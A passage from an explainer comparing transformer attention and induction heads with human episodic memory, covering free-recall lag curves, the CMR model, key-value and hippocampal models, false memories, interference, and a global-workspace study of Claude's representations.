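| +1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| +2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| +4 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

A single list can produce extreme values, such as the 1.00 at lag −3, so researchers combine many lists and find two tendencies. People usually follow a recalled word with one they studied close to it (*temporal contiguity*), and they move forwards through the list more often than backwards (*forward asymmetry*). The most likely lag is +1, followed by −1, +2 and −2.

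The serial position curve is usually U-shaped, with better recall at the start (*primacy*) and end (*recency*) of the list. For example, *The Interference Gap* (2026) reports human scores of 78.3% at position 1, 52.1% at position 10 and 84.7% at position 20.

### A context that drifts from word to word

The *contextual maintenance and retrieval model*, or CMR, explains contiguity and forward asymmetry with a vector called the temporal context, which holds a fading record of recent words. Each new word changes the context a little:

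$$t_i=\rho\,t_{i-1}+\beta\,t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word i, and $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what that word adds. A larger β makes the context change faster, and ρ keeps the context vector's length at 1. During study, the model stores each word together with the context just before it, $t_{i-1}$.

Recalling a word brings back some of its old context. In a simple version where each word initially adds only its own vector f, recalling word j adds

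$$t^{\text{IN}}=(1-\gamma)\,f_j+\gamma\,t_{j-1}$$

where γ sets the share of the old context. The model then favours words whose stored contexts resemble the updated one.

The table shows the results of these formulas for the five-word list with β = 0.7, after the model recalls "coin". It gives how closely the vector that "coin" adds matches the context stored with each remaining word, excluding context carried over from earlier recalls.

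| Word | Lag | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | −2 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| river | −1 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| bread | +1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| glove | +2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With γ = 1, "coin" brings back only its old context, which is equally similar to the contexts on either side. With γ = 0, "coin" adds only its own vector, which entered the context after the word appeared and so matches only later words. Values of γ between 0 and 1 produce both contiguity and forward asymmetry.

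If β is 1 and γ is 0, the context contains only the latest word. "Bread" is then the only match after "coin", and the model recalls the list in its exact order.

### Two routes to the next word

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares CMR with induction heads. In the two-layer construction described earlier, the second head searches labels left by the first. Small transformers can also predict the next token in another way, which Ji-An and colleagues consider closer to CMR.

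Given "red 7 blue 4 red", the first head attends to the earlier "red" and retrieves its position. The second head uses that position as its query and attends to the next token, "7". Similarly, in CMR a word retrieves its old context, and the updated context retrieves the next word. The context therefore plays the same role as a position vector in the transformer.

The correspondence is inexact. CMR builds its context one word at a time, so the context depends on which words came before, whereas a transformer can have all its position vectors at once. CMR's lookups are also linear, without a softmax. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers. We cannot determine this from attention curves, because both mechanisms lead to the same next token.

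### How well CMR fits attention scores

Ji-An and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-2 Small, eight Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The prompt contained 100 common tokens in random order, followed by the same list. For each head, they averaged the attention scores from tokens in the second copy to tokens within five places of their first occurrence.

Induction heads in GPT-2 Small showed both tendencies seen in human free recall. Their scores were higher for tokens within two places of the first occurrence than for tokens four or more places away, and higher for tokens after it than for tokens before it. Across the models, heads that fitted CMR well were most common in the middle and late layers.

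To measure the fit, the researchers searched for the CMR settings that best reproduced each head's curve. The *CMR distance* is the average squared difference between the head's curve and the CMR curve, divided by the variance of the head's scores. For the top 20 induction heads, the average distance was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable settings. Results were similar for the top 50, 100 and 200 heads.

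This comparison is less decisive than it looks, partly because CMR has four adjustable settings for only 11 lags. If the variance is taken across lags, a flat line would also score 1.0, so the bell curves apparently fitted no better. This suggests a problem with the baseline, because a narrow bell curve can reproduce a single peak at +1 and should have fitted better. A more useful baseline would have a peak at +1 and equal scores at all other lags, as simple copying predicts.

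CMR also fitted a head in GPT-2 Small that attends mainly to the earlier copy of the current token (lag 0), so a good fit does not show that a head is an induction head.

The fitted values of β were in the same range as those for human recall and rose early in training. But the raw attention scores were on a different scale from human recall, so the similarity is in the shape of the curves.

The researchers also removed the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance and tested the models on ordinary web text. To estimate how much each model gained from extra context, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In most models, removing these heads reduced this advantage more than removing random heads did. The researchers caution that other properties of these heads could explain the result. The heads might help because they copy useful words, whether or not their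 attention resembles human recall.

### How the pattern emerges during training

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium from random starting weights to see when these patterns appear. They used repeated lists of 500 tokens and averaged the results over ten random orders. They counted a head as an induction head if its score was highest at lag +1 among lags from −10 to +10.

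Before training, 4 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small met this criterion. If every lag were equally likely to have the highest score, about seven would meet it on average. After 1,000 training steps on Wikipedia text, 19 heads met it. Most of the trained model's heads showed some preference for nearby, early or recent tokens, and the preference for nearby tokens was strongest in later layers.

The contiguity effect was narrower than in people. Scores fell gradually on the forward side but not on the backward side. In most heads the decline had a time constant of two to four tokens. With a time constant of three, the effect at lag +4 is about 37% of its size at +1.

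Mistry and colleagues also varied the strength of the position vectors in GPT-2 Small by multiplying them by a fixed number.

| Strength | Induction heads | Their average induction score | Average time constant (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.0010 | 29.1 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0006 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0024 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.0038 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.0055 | 34.1 |

The induction score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token after an earlier match. Without position vectors, there were no more induction heads than expected by chance. All five models still predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 19.7 to 19.8. The recall-like pattern therefore depends considerably on how the designer represents position, and a small model can reach the same overall performance without showing much of this pattern.

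Mistry and colleagues then gave each model 500 tokens in random order, repeated the middle one, and measured the probability the model assigned to each listed token coming next. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. Ablating the heads with induction scores above 0.01, about 5% of the total, eliminated this peak. Ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

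### Larger models favour the exact next word

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran the same output test on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each model and an instruction-tuned version, which has further training to follow requests, and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders.

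Five of the eight models had a clear peak at +1. Base Mistral instead favoured repeating the current word, and both Llama models were almost flat. The other lags stayed near a common baseline, apart from a slight rise at the end of the list in some models. The peak was therefore much narrower than the human curve, which is also raised at −1, +2 and −2.

The table gives the probability at +1 for the five models with a clear peak. For the instruction-tuned models, the first column shows the result after ablating one random head.

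| Model | Intact or nearly intact | Without 100 induction heads | Without 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma, base | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.4% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.4% |

Removing induction heads lowered the peak in all five models, while removing random heads raised it in four. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads may oppose copying. Base Gemma is an exception, because removing random heads lowered its peak almost as much as removing induction heads did. The results for removing more than 100 heads need checking, since removing 200 and 300 random heads gave identical values in each of the four base models.

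The probabilities were also low. Base Qwen gave the word at +1 slightly less than 0.2%, which is what each of the 500 listed words would get from an even spread. The peak marks the listed word with the highest probability, but the model might still be unlikely to produce it.

Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from all layers. This suggests that the preference for the next word comes from heads throughout the network rather than from one compact module.

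A second task required actual recall: the model saw examples of 14-letter lists followed by exact copies, then had to copy a new list. Instruction-tuned Llama, which had an almost flat curve in the first test, now moved to the next item with a probability of 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. With 100 heads removed, the difference was small (0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for random heads), presumably because the damage had become too general. Llama was therefore able to continue a list, and its flat curve in the first test showed that it had not treated the repeated word as a cue to do so.

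### What else could produce the curve

The simplest alternative to human-like memory is the match-and-copy rule of an induction head, which produces a peak at a lag of +1 without any drifting context. CMR can produce the same peak when β is 1 and γ is 0, so it can also fit heads that only copy. The raised probabilities at lags of −1 and −2 in the human curve would distinguish CMR from copying, but the larger models' outputs lacked them.

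Position vectors could explain the gradual decline after +1. Mistry and colleagues found that the vectors for nearby positions became more similar during training, so a query for one position could partly match the next few. This resembles CMR, in which neighbouring words have similar contexts, but CMR's context also depends on the words themselves. An experiment could separate the two explanations by placing some of the repeated word's original neighbours before it in a new order. CMR predicts that this would strengthen retrieval from the original neighbourhood, but it should have no effect if retrieval depends on position vectors alone.

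Because Ji-An's prompts repeated a whole list in the same order, the token at lag +1 was always 99 places back. A head that always attended 99 places back would therefore also produce the peak at that lag, without matching any words. Such a head is unlikely, but varying the distance would rule it out.

Familiar word pairs are a less likely cause because all three studies used random orders. The 5,000 orders in the 2026 study are a stronger control than the ten that Mistry and colleagues used for attention scores. Text statistics could still explain why models learn to copy, because ordinary text often repeats phrases and training on it therefore rewards copying.

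Attention scores also differ from recall responses. Ji-An and colleagues measured scores before the softmax, and the softmax can turn a gradual curve into a sharp one. The repeated prompt supplies the second list in full, so the model never chooses which word to recall next. In free recall, each choice affects the later ones, and people rarely gain anything by repeating a word they have already recalled.

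### The same peak without attention heads

If the peak at +1 were specific to attention, models without attention heads should not show it. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers with three *state-space* or recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. Each prompt repeated one token several times, with random tokens between the occurrences, and ended with that token. The random tokens had the same mixture on average at every position, so common words could not favour one position.

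All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences. They still favoured those tokens when the researchers changed the number of repetitions or the spacing, so a preference for one fixed distance cannot explain the result. Models differed in whether they favoured early or late occurrences, but this difference did not consistently separate transformers from the others.

Removing the 5% of internal channels that seemed most important for this behaviour reduced the signal by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. Removing only 1% had inconsistent effects. These results show that other architectures can produce a sharp peak similar to the one the 2026 study describes as "a transformer-specific retrieval phenomenon".

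A harder test in *Beyond Semantics* used five three-token sequences, placed far apart, that shared a middle token, such as "B A H" and "X A M". When the prompt ended with "X A", most models gave "M" the highest probability of the five possible endings, with smaller peaks for the others. Matching two tokens instead of one would be enough to produce this result, although it resembles recalling one episode among several similar ones. Oskin found that some attention heads in Mistral-7B favour longer matches.

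### Models trained to recall lists

*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) measured actual recall by training GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. The models had to write out every word, and the training answers were in random order so that no order was correct. The trained models recalled the lists almost perfectly. They usually started at the beginning and moved forward in order, a pattern they could not have learned from familiar phrases in ordinary text.

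Changing the task changed the serial position curve. When the models had to recall only the last one to seven words, they showed recency. When they had to do both tasks, the GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped curve. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now began recall from either end of the list. The same architecture can therefore produce primacy, recency or both, depending on what it is trained to do.

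Salvatore and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network on full recall. A recurrent network showed strong primacy and a preference for lag +1. T5, a transformer whose encoder can read the list in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start recall at any of them. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model processes the list in one direction. But T5 differs from the other models in several ways, so a better test would change only the attention mask.

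Recurrent networks may also be closer to CMR in their mechanism, since both update a context one word at a time. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) reports that recurrent translation models with attention have components that correspond directly to CMR's, and that one such model explains human recall as well as context-based memory models do. Equal fits don't show which model is right, because memory models with incompatible assumptions can produce the same phenomena (*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, 2025).

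Salvatore and colleagues traced the transformers' primacy effect partly to attention sinks at the start of the input. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect and reduced recall across the whole list, but it did not significantly affect performance when the models had to recall only the last few words. Disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses, which suggests that the first token has a special role in recalling the full list. CMR's drifting context has no counterpart to this role, so primacy in transformers may have a different cause from primacy in people, even where the two look similar.

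## Limits of the analogy with human memory

Two groups of researchers have made the strongest case for the analogy by comparing the equations of attention with theories of how the brain stores memories, rather than using recall curves to compare the behavior of models and people.

### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) proposes that the brain separates the information it uses to find a memory (the key) from the memory's content (the value). In this account, the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values. Keys and values need different properties. For example, memories of two visits to the same café need keys that are easy to tell apart, while both values should represent the café accurately.

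An early model of this kind adds up products of key and value vectors in one matrix:

$$M=\sum_n k_n^{T}v_n,\qquad qM=\sum_n (q\cdot k_n)\,v_n$$

The first sum is a simple form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection between two cells gets stronger when they are active together. In the second, a query q retrieves each value in proportion to how well q matches that value's key. Scaling the matches and passing them through a softmax turns the model into attention.

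Many other systems also have a key-value form. Gershman and colleagues review proofs that these include several classical memory models and even an ordinary linear layer trained by gradient descent. A good fit between the brain and the key-value form is therefore only weak evidence that the brain works like a transformer.

The evidence for dividing keys and values between two brain regions is indirect. In one experiment cited as evidence, rats learned to expect a shock in one place. A day later they froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a second place. A brief return to the first place restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. One would expect this result if hippocampal keys select particular memories, but also if the hippocampus itself stores the details of the place.

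People can also often judge whether they know an answer before they can produce it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that in these cases the query has matched a key but the value has not been retrieved. An attention head has no obvious equivalent, because softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so they do not directly show whether anything matched well. A head might still signal a poor match by attending to an attention sink.

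Gershman and colleagues call these links speculative, and nobody has yet tested one of their predictions. As an animal or person learns to distinguish overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for those routes become less similar. The key-value account implies that this change should be reversible.

### A hippocampal model rewritten as attention

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) starts from an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which moves around a grid and predicts what it will see next. For example, it might start at a cat, then go north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. A step west would return it to the cat. If the model has learned that these four moves cancel out, it can predict the cat even if it has never taken that last step before.

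The model updates a location vector g with each move and binds it to the current observation x by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Whittington and colleagues showed that retrieving an observation from these stored products reduces to

$$x^{\text{retrieved}}=\alpha\sum_{\tau}(g_t\cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau$$

In the equation above, the present location is the query, past locations are the keys and past observations are the values, so the equation is attention without the softmax. The derivation covers a single retrieval step and leaves out the network's non-linear function. It also treats some additional weights as a constant α, which the researchers consider likely but do not prove. If two stored locations score 4 and 2, the equation gives the first observation twice the weight of the second, while a softmax gives it about 7.4 times the weight.

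They then trained a transformer of this form. Its queries and keys depend only on position, its values depend only on observations, and each query can match only earlier positions. It learns its position vectors through a recurrent update that depends on the direction of movement. After training, these vectors resembled grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. The units that compute the softmax resembled place cells, which are active at particular locations.

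Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematical relationship, not on this resemblance. That relationship is between two models, so extending it to the brain depends on how well the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine describes the hippocampus. In a new environment, for example, the simulated place cells switch to firing at random locations, whereas real ones tend to switch to locations that fit grid cell activity.

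The result is also difficult to extend to language models. The modified transformer separates address from item by design, while an ordinary language model can mix the two in its keys. People with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language, which led Whittington and colleagues to suggest that the cortex might perform transformer-like computations of its own.

### Behaviour, algorithm and biology

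The analogy can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The same successes and errors on matched tasks, including conditions that played no part in fitting the comparison |
| Same algorithm | Interventions on the intermediate steps in both systems, with results that rival algorithms do not predict |
| Same biological mechanism | Recordings and interventions that identify the cells, connections and learning rules behind those steps |

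Several algorithms can produce the same behaviour, as with circuits in a single network, so evidence that two systems behave alike does not automatically show that they use the same algorithm. Gershman and colleagues describe hippocampal models that use key-value memory, as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does, but with fixed random keys instead of learned locations. The models with fixed keys lose accuracy gradually as they store more, as people do, whereas many models that learn their keys fail abruptly.

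*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the transformer as functionally close to the hippocampus. The analogy does not extend to anatomy, so the paper makes no claim about biological mechanism. How neurons could implement key-value memory remains an open question.

### Exact records and false memories

A text-generating transformer keeps exact records of its context window, the stretch of text it can use at one time, and later words do not alter those records. Human memory seems to involve more reconstruction. For example, people can remember words they never saw.

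Psychologists study false memories with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task. People read a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that leaves out the word connecting them, here "sleep". The standard lists, which *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* also uses, contain 15 associates of the missing word in order of strength of association.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave 12 lists to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and asked whether particular words were on them. In the human study it uses for comparison, people wrongly recognised 70% of the missing words. The larger language models were not susceptible to this error, which the paper attributes to more reliable encoding.

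This is a clear difference in behaviour, but the conditions did not match. The lists were still in the models' prompt, so the task was closer to checking a written list than to remembering one. A fairer test would block attention to the lists when the questions arrive, or train a model on the lists and then question it without them in the prompt.

An exact record also does not guarantee exact retrieval, because a head can still blend items with similar keys.

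### Interference and decay

If similar keys compete, forgetting can happen without loss of stored information. Gershman and colleagues argue that this competition is the main cause of human forgetting. In a 1970 experiment, people studied a series of word lists and then recalled the one before the last. Their recall depended on the length of that list, not the length of the final one. If new words had displaced old ones, a longer final list should have made recall worse.

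In another cited study, people learned to associate words with locations. Over time, they became less likely to recall a location at all, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before. This suggests that the memories had become harder to retrieve but not less precise.

Several results for transformers fit the same pattern. Variengien and Winsor found that when distracting text misled models, restoring the request brought back most of the correct answers, so the models still had access to the story. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that adding competing groups weakened positional retrieval more than adding filler did. *Unable to Forget* (2025) argues that *proactive interference*, the psychological term for earlier material disrupting memory for later material, limits language models' working memory in ways that context length does not explain.

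In attention, similar items interfere much more than unrelated ones. The table shows the softmax weight on a target with a score of 6 when it competes with unrelated items that score 0 or similar items that score 5.

| Number of competitors | Weight on target, unrelated items | Weight on target, similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Interference is one of the better parts of the analogy, because people and transformers may both lose access to an item when they cannot distinguish its key from others. However, the evidence is mainly behavioural, and distance can also matter. Oskin's models rarely found an item 32,000 tokens away when the question used none of its words, although the stored records had not decayed.

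### From context to lasting memory

Human memory has no close counterpart to the edge of the context window. Each token inside the window has its own key and value, which tokens outside it lack. People recall a gradually smaller share of a list as it gets longer, and they can remember some things for decades with little rehearsal.

The theory of *complementary learning systems* assigns memory for particular events to the hippocampus and general knowledge to the neocortex. One could compare the context window with the hippocampus and the model's weights with the neocortex. In the brain, however, *consolidation* turns new memories into lasting ones. A standard language model's weights stay fixed during use, so nothing from a conversation persists unless another system saves the text or developers train on it.

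Further training is also an imperfect substitute for consolidation. In a simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9% during the second task. When the researchers amplified the part of the weights that came from the first task, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

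The paper compares this recovery to experiments that restore lost memories in animals by stimulating particular cells. The recovery shows that the information was still in the weights, but the experimenters had to know which changes to the weights came from the first task. The network had no way to find and strengthen those changes itself.

### The global-workspace claim

The comparisons so far concern stored memories. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares language models with the small part of mental activity that people can report and reason with. According to *global workspace theory*, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read.

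Gurnee and colleagues looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The *Jacobian lens* method uses a matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The *J-space* consists of activations that can be expressed with a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

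The method selects directions by their effect on output, so one would expect them to influence what the model reports. A stronger test is whether they also influence its reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8 without mentioning a spider. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

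To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activation, researchers used other methods to find concept vectors, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect.

| Test | Jacobian-lens directions | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the item that the model reports | 88% | 59% | 5% |
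| Changing an unspoken step in its reasoning | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part typically accounted for less than a sixth of each vector's variance. When the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the first test and to 6% in the second.

The J-space affected some uses of a piece of information but not others. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French" for a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions at every position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions.

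These interventions are good evidence that the model uses some of the same representations for reasoning and for reports. The division between flexible and automatic tasks is less secure, because Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, automatic tasks would bypass the J-space whatever the experiments found. The Spanish passage avoids this problem because continuing text is what language models are trained most to do.

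The J-space also does not yet explain structured retrieval. The lens lists active words without showing how they are related. If it listed "Ann", "Pete", "pie" and "jam", a reader could not tell whether Ann or Pete loves pie.

### How closely the workspace resembles the human one

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark but describe several differences. They developed the neuronal version of workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They wrote their reply after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team, who added analyses partly in response to their questions.

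Gurnee and colleagues tested a model for something similar to *ignition*, the sudden spread of activity through the brain when a stimulus becomes conscious. They mixed the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed.

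This result favours the analogy, although the switch appeared in the whole activation as well as in the J-space. A network that has to settle on one of two names might behave this way without a workspace.

Capacity is harder to compare because several Jacobian-lens directions can represent one idea. About 25 directions are active at once, whereas most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When all 80 words in a list came from one category, nearly all of them, including words the model had not yet read, appeared in the J-space after it had read the first few.

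This activation of unread words resembles psychologists' explanation of false memories, in which people store the general meaning of a list and mistake a related word for one they saw. A language model may activate the same kind of related words, but its exact record of the text may prevent the error. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments used different models. Blocking attention to the list during the false-memory experiment would test it. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then more often wrongly recognise related words that were not on the list.

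The workspaces also differ in how they keep information active. Dehaene and Naccache point out that loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace, while a transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers. Successive layers can partly substitute for a loop, and a model can also write a word and read it back. But attention can retrieve earlier representations, so a transformer depends less on sustained activity. The J-space also uses directions in units that carry other information, whereas the neuronal theory predicts cells specialised for the workspace.

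Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. Their evidence supports the view that Claude and the brain share some functions, and their interventions support a partial account of the algorithm Claude uses. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an independent replication, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

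### Deliberate recall and lived events

People can decide to bring something to mind. To test for a similar ability, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" became one of the strongest directions in the J-space, although the word did not appear in the output. When asked to calculate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the model represented "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

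The model's control over what it represented was imperfect. It represented a concept less often when told to ignore it than when told to think about it, but more often than when given no instruction. People show a similar effect when they try not to think about a white bear.

People can also keep searching for a memory, and they sometimes recover it after repeated attempts or with a better cue. A transformer can continue a search beyond its last layer only by writing out intermediate steps, which also reduces the load on the workspace. Removing J-space directions harmed Claude's performance on maths problems much less when Claude wrote out its reasoning.

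*Episodic memory* is memory for events at a particular time and place, and in people it usually comes with a sense of having been there. Dehaene and Naccache say that one of the key differences between Claude and the human mind is that Claude lacks an enduring episodic memory. Saving old conversations could give a model the facts of an event, but the model would process them like any other text.

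A model's statements about its experiences are weak evidence that it remembers living through them. Removing J-space directions made Claude's descriptions of its own processing more detached and mechanical. The removal had the same effect on Claude's description of an imagined person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore supports language about experience whether or not the model is describing itself.

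Researchers could test for part of episodic memory by giving a model the same conversation twice, once as its own earlier exchange and once as someone else's transcript. If the model treated the two differently in ways that the labels alone did not explain, it would have some record of its own part in the event. The test would not show whether any feeling accompanied that record. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out.
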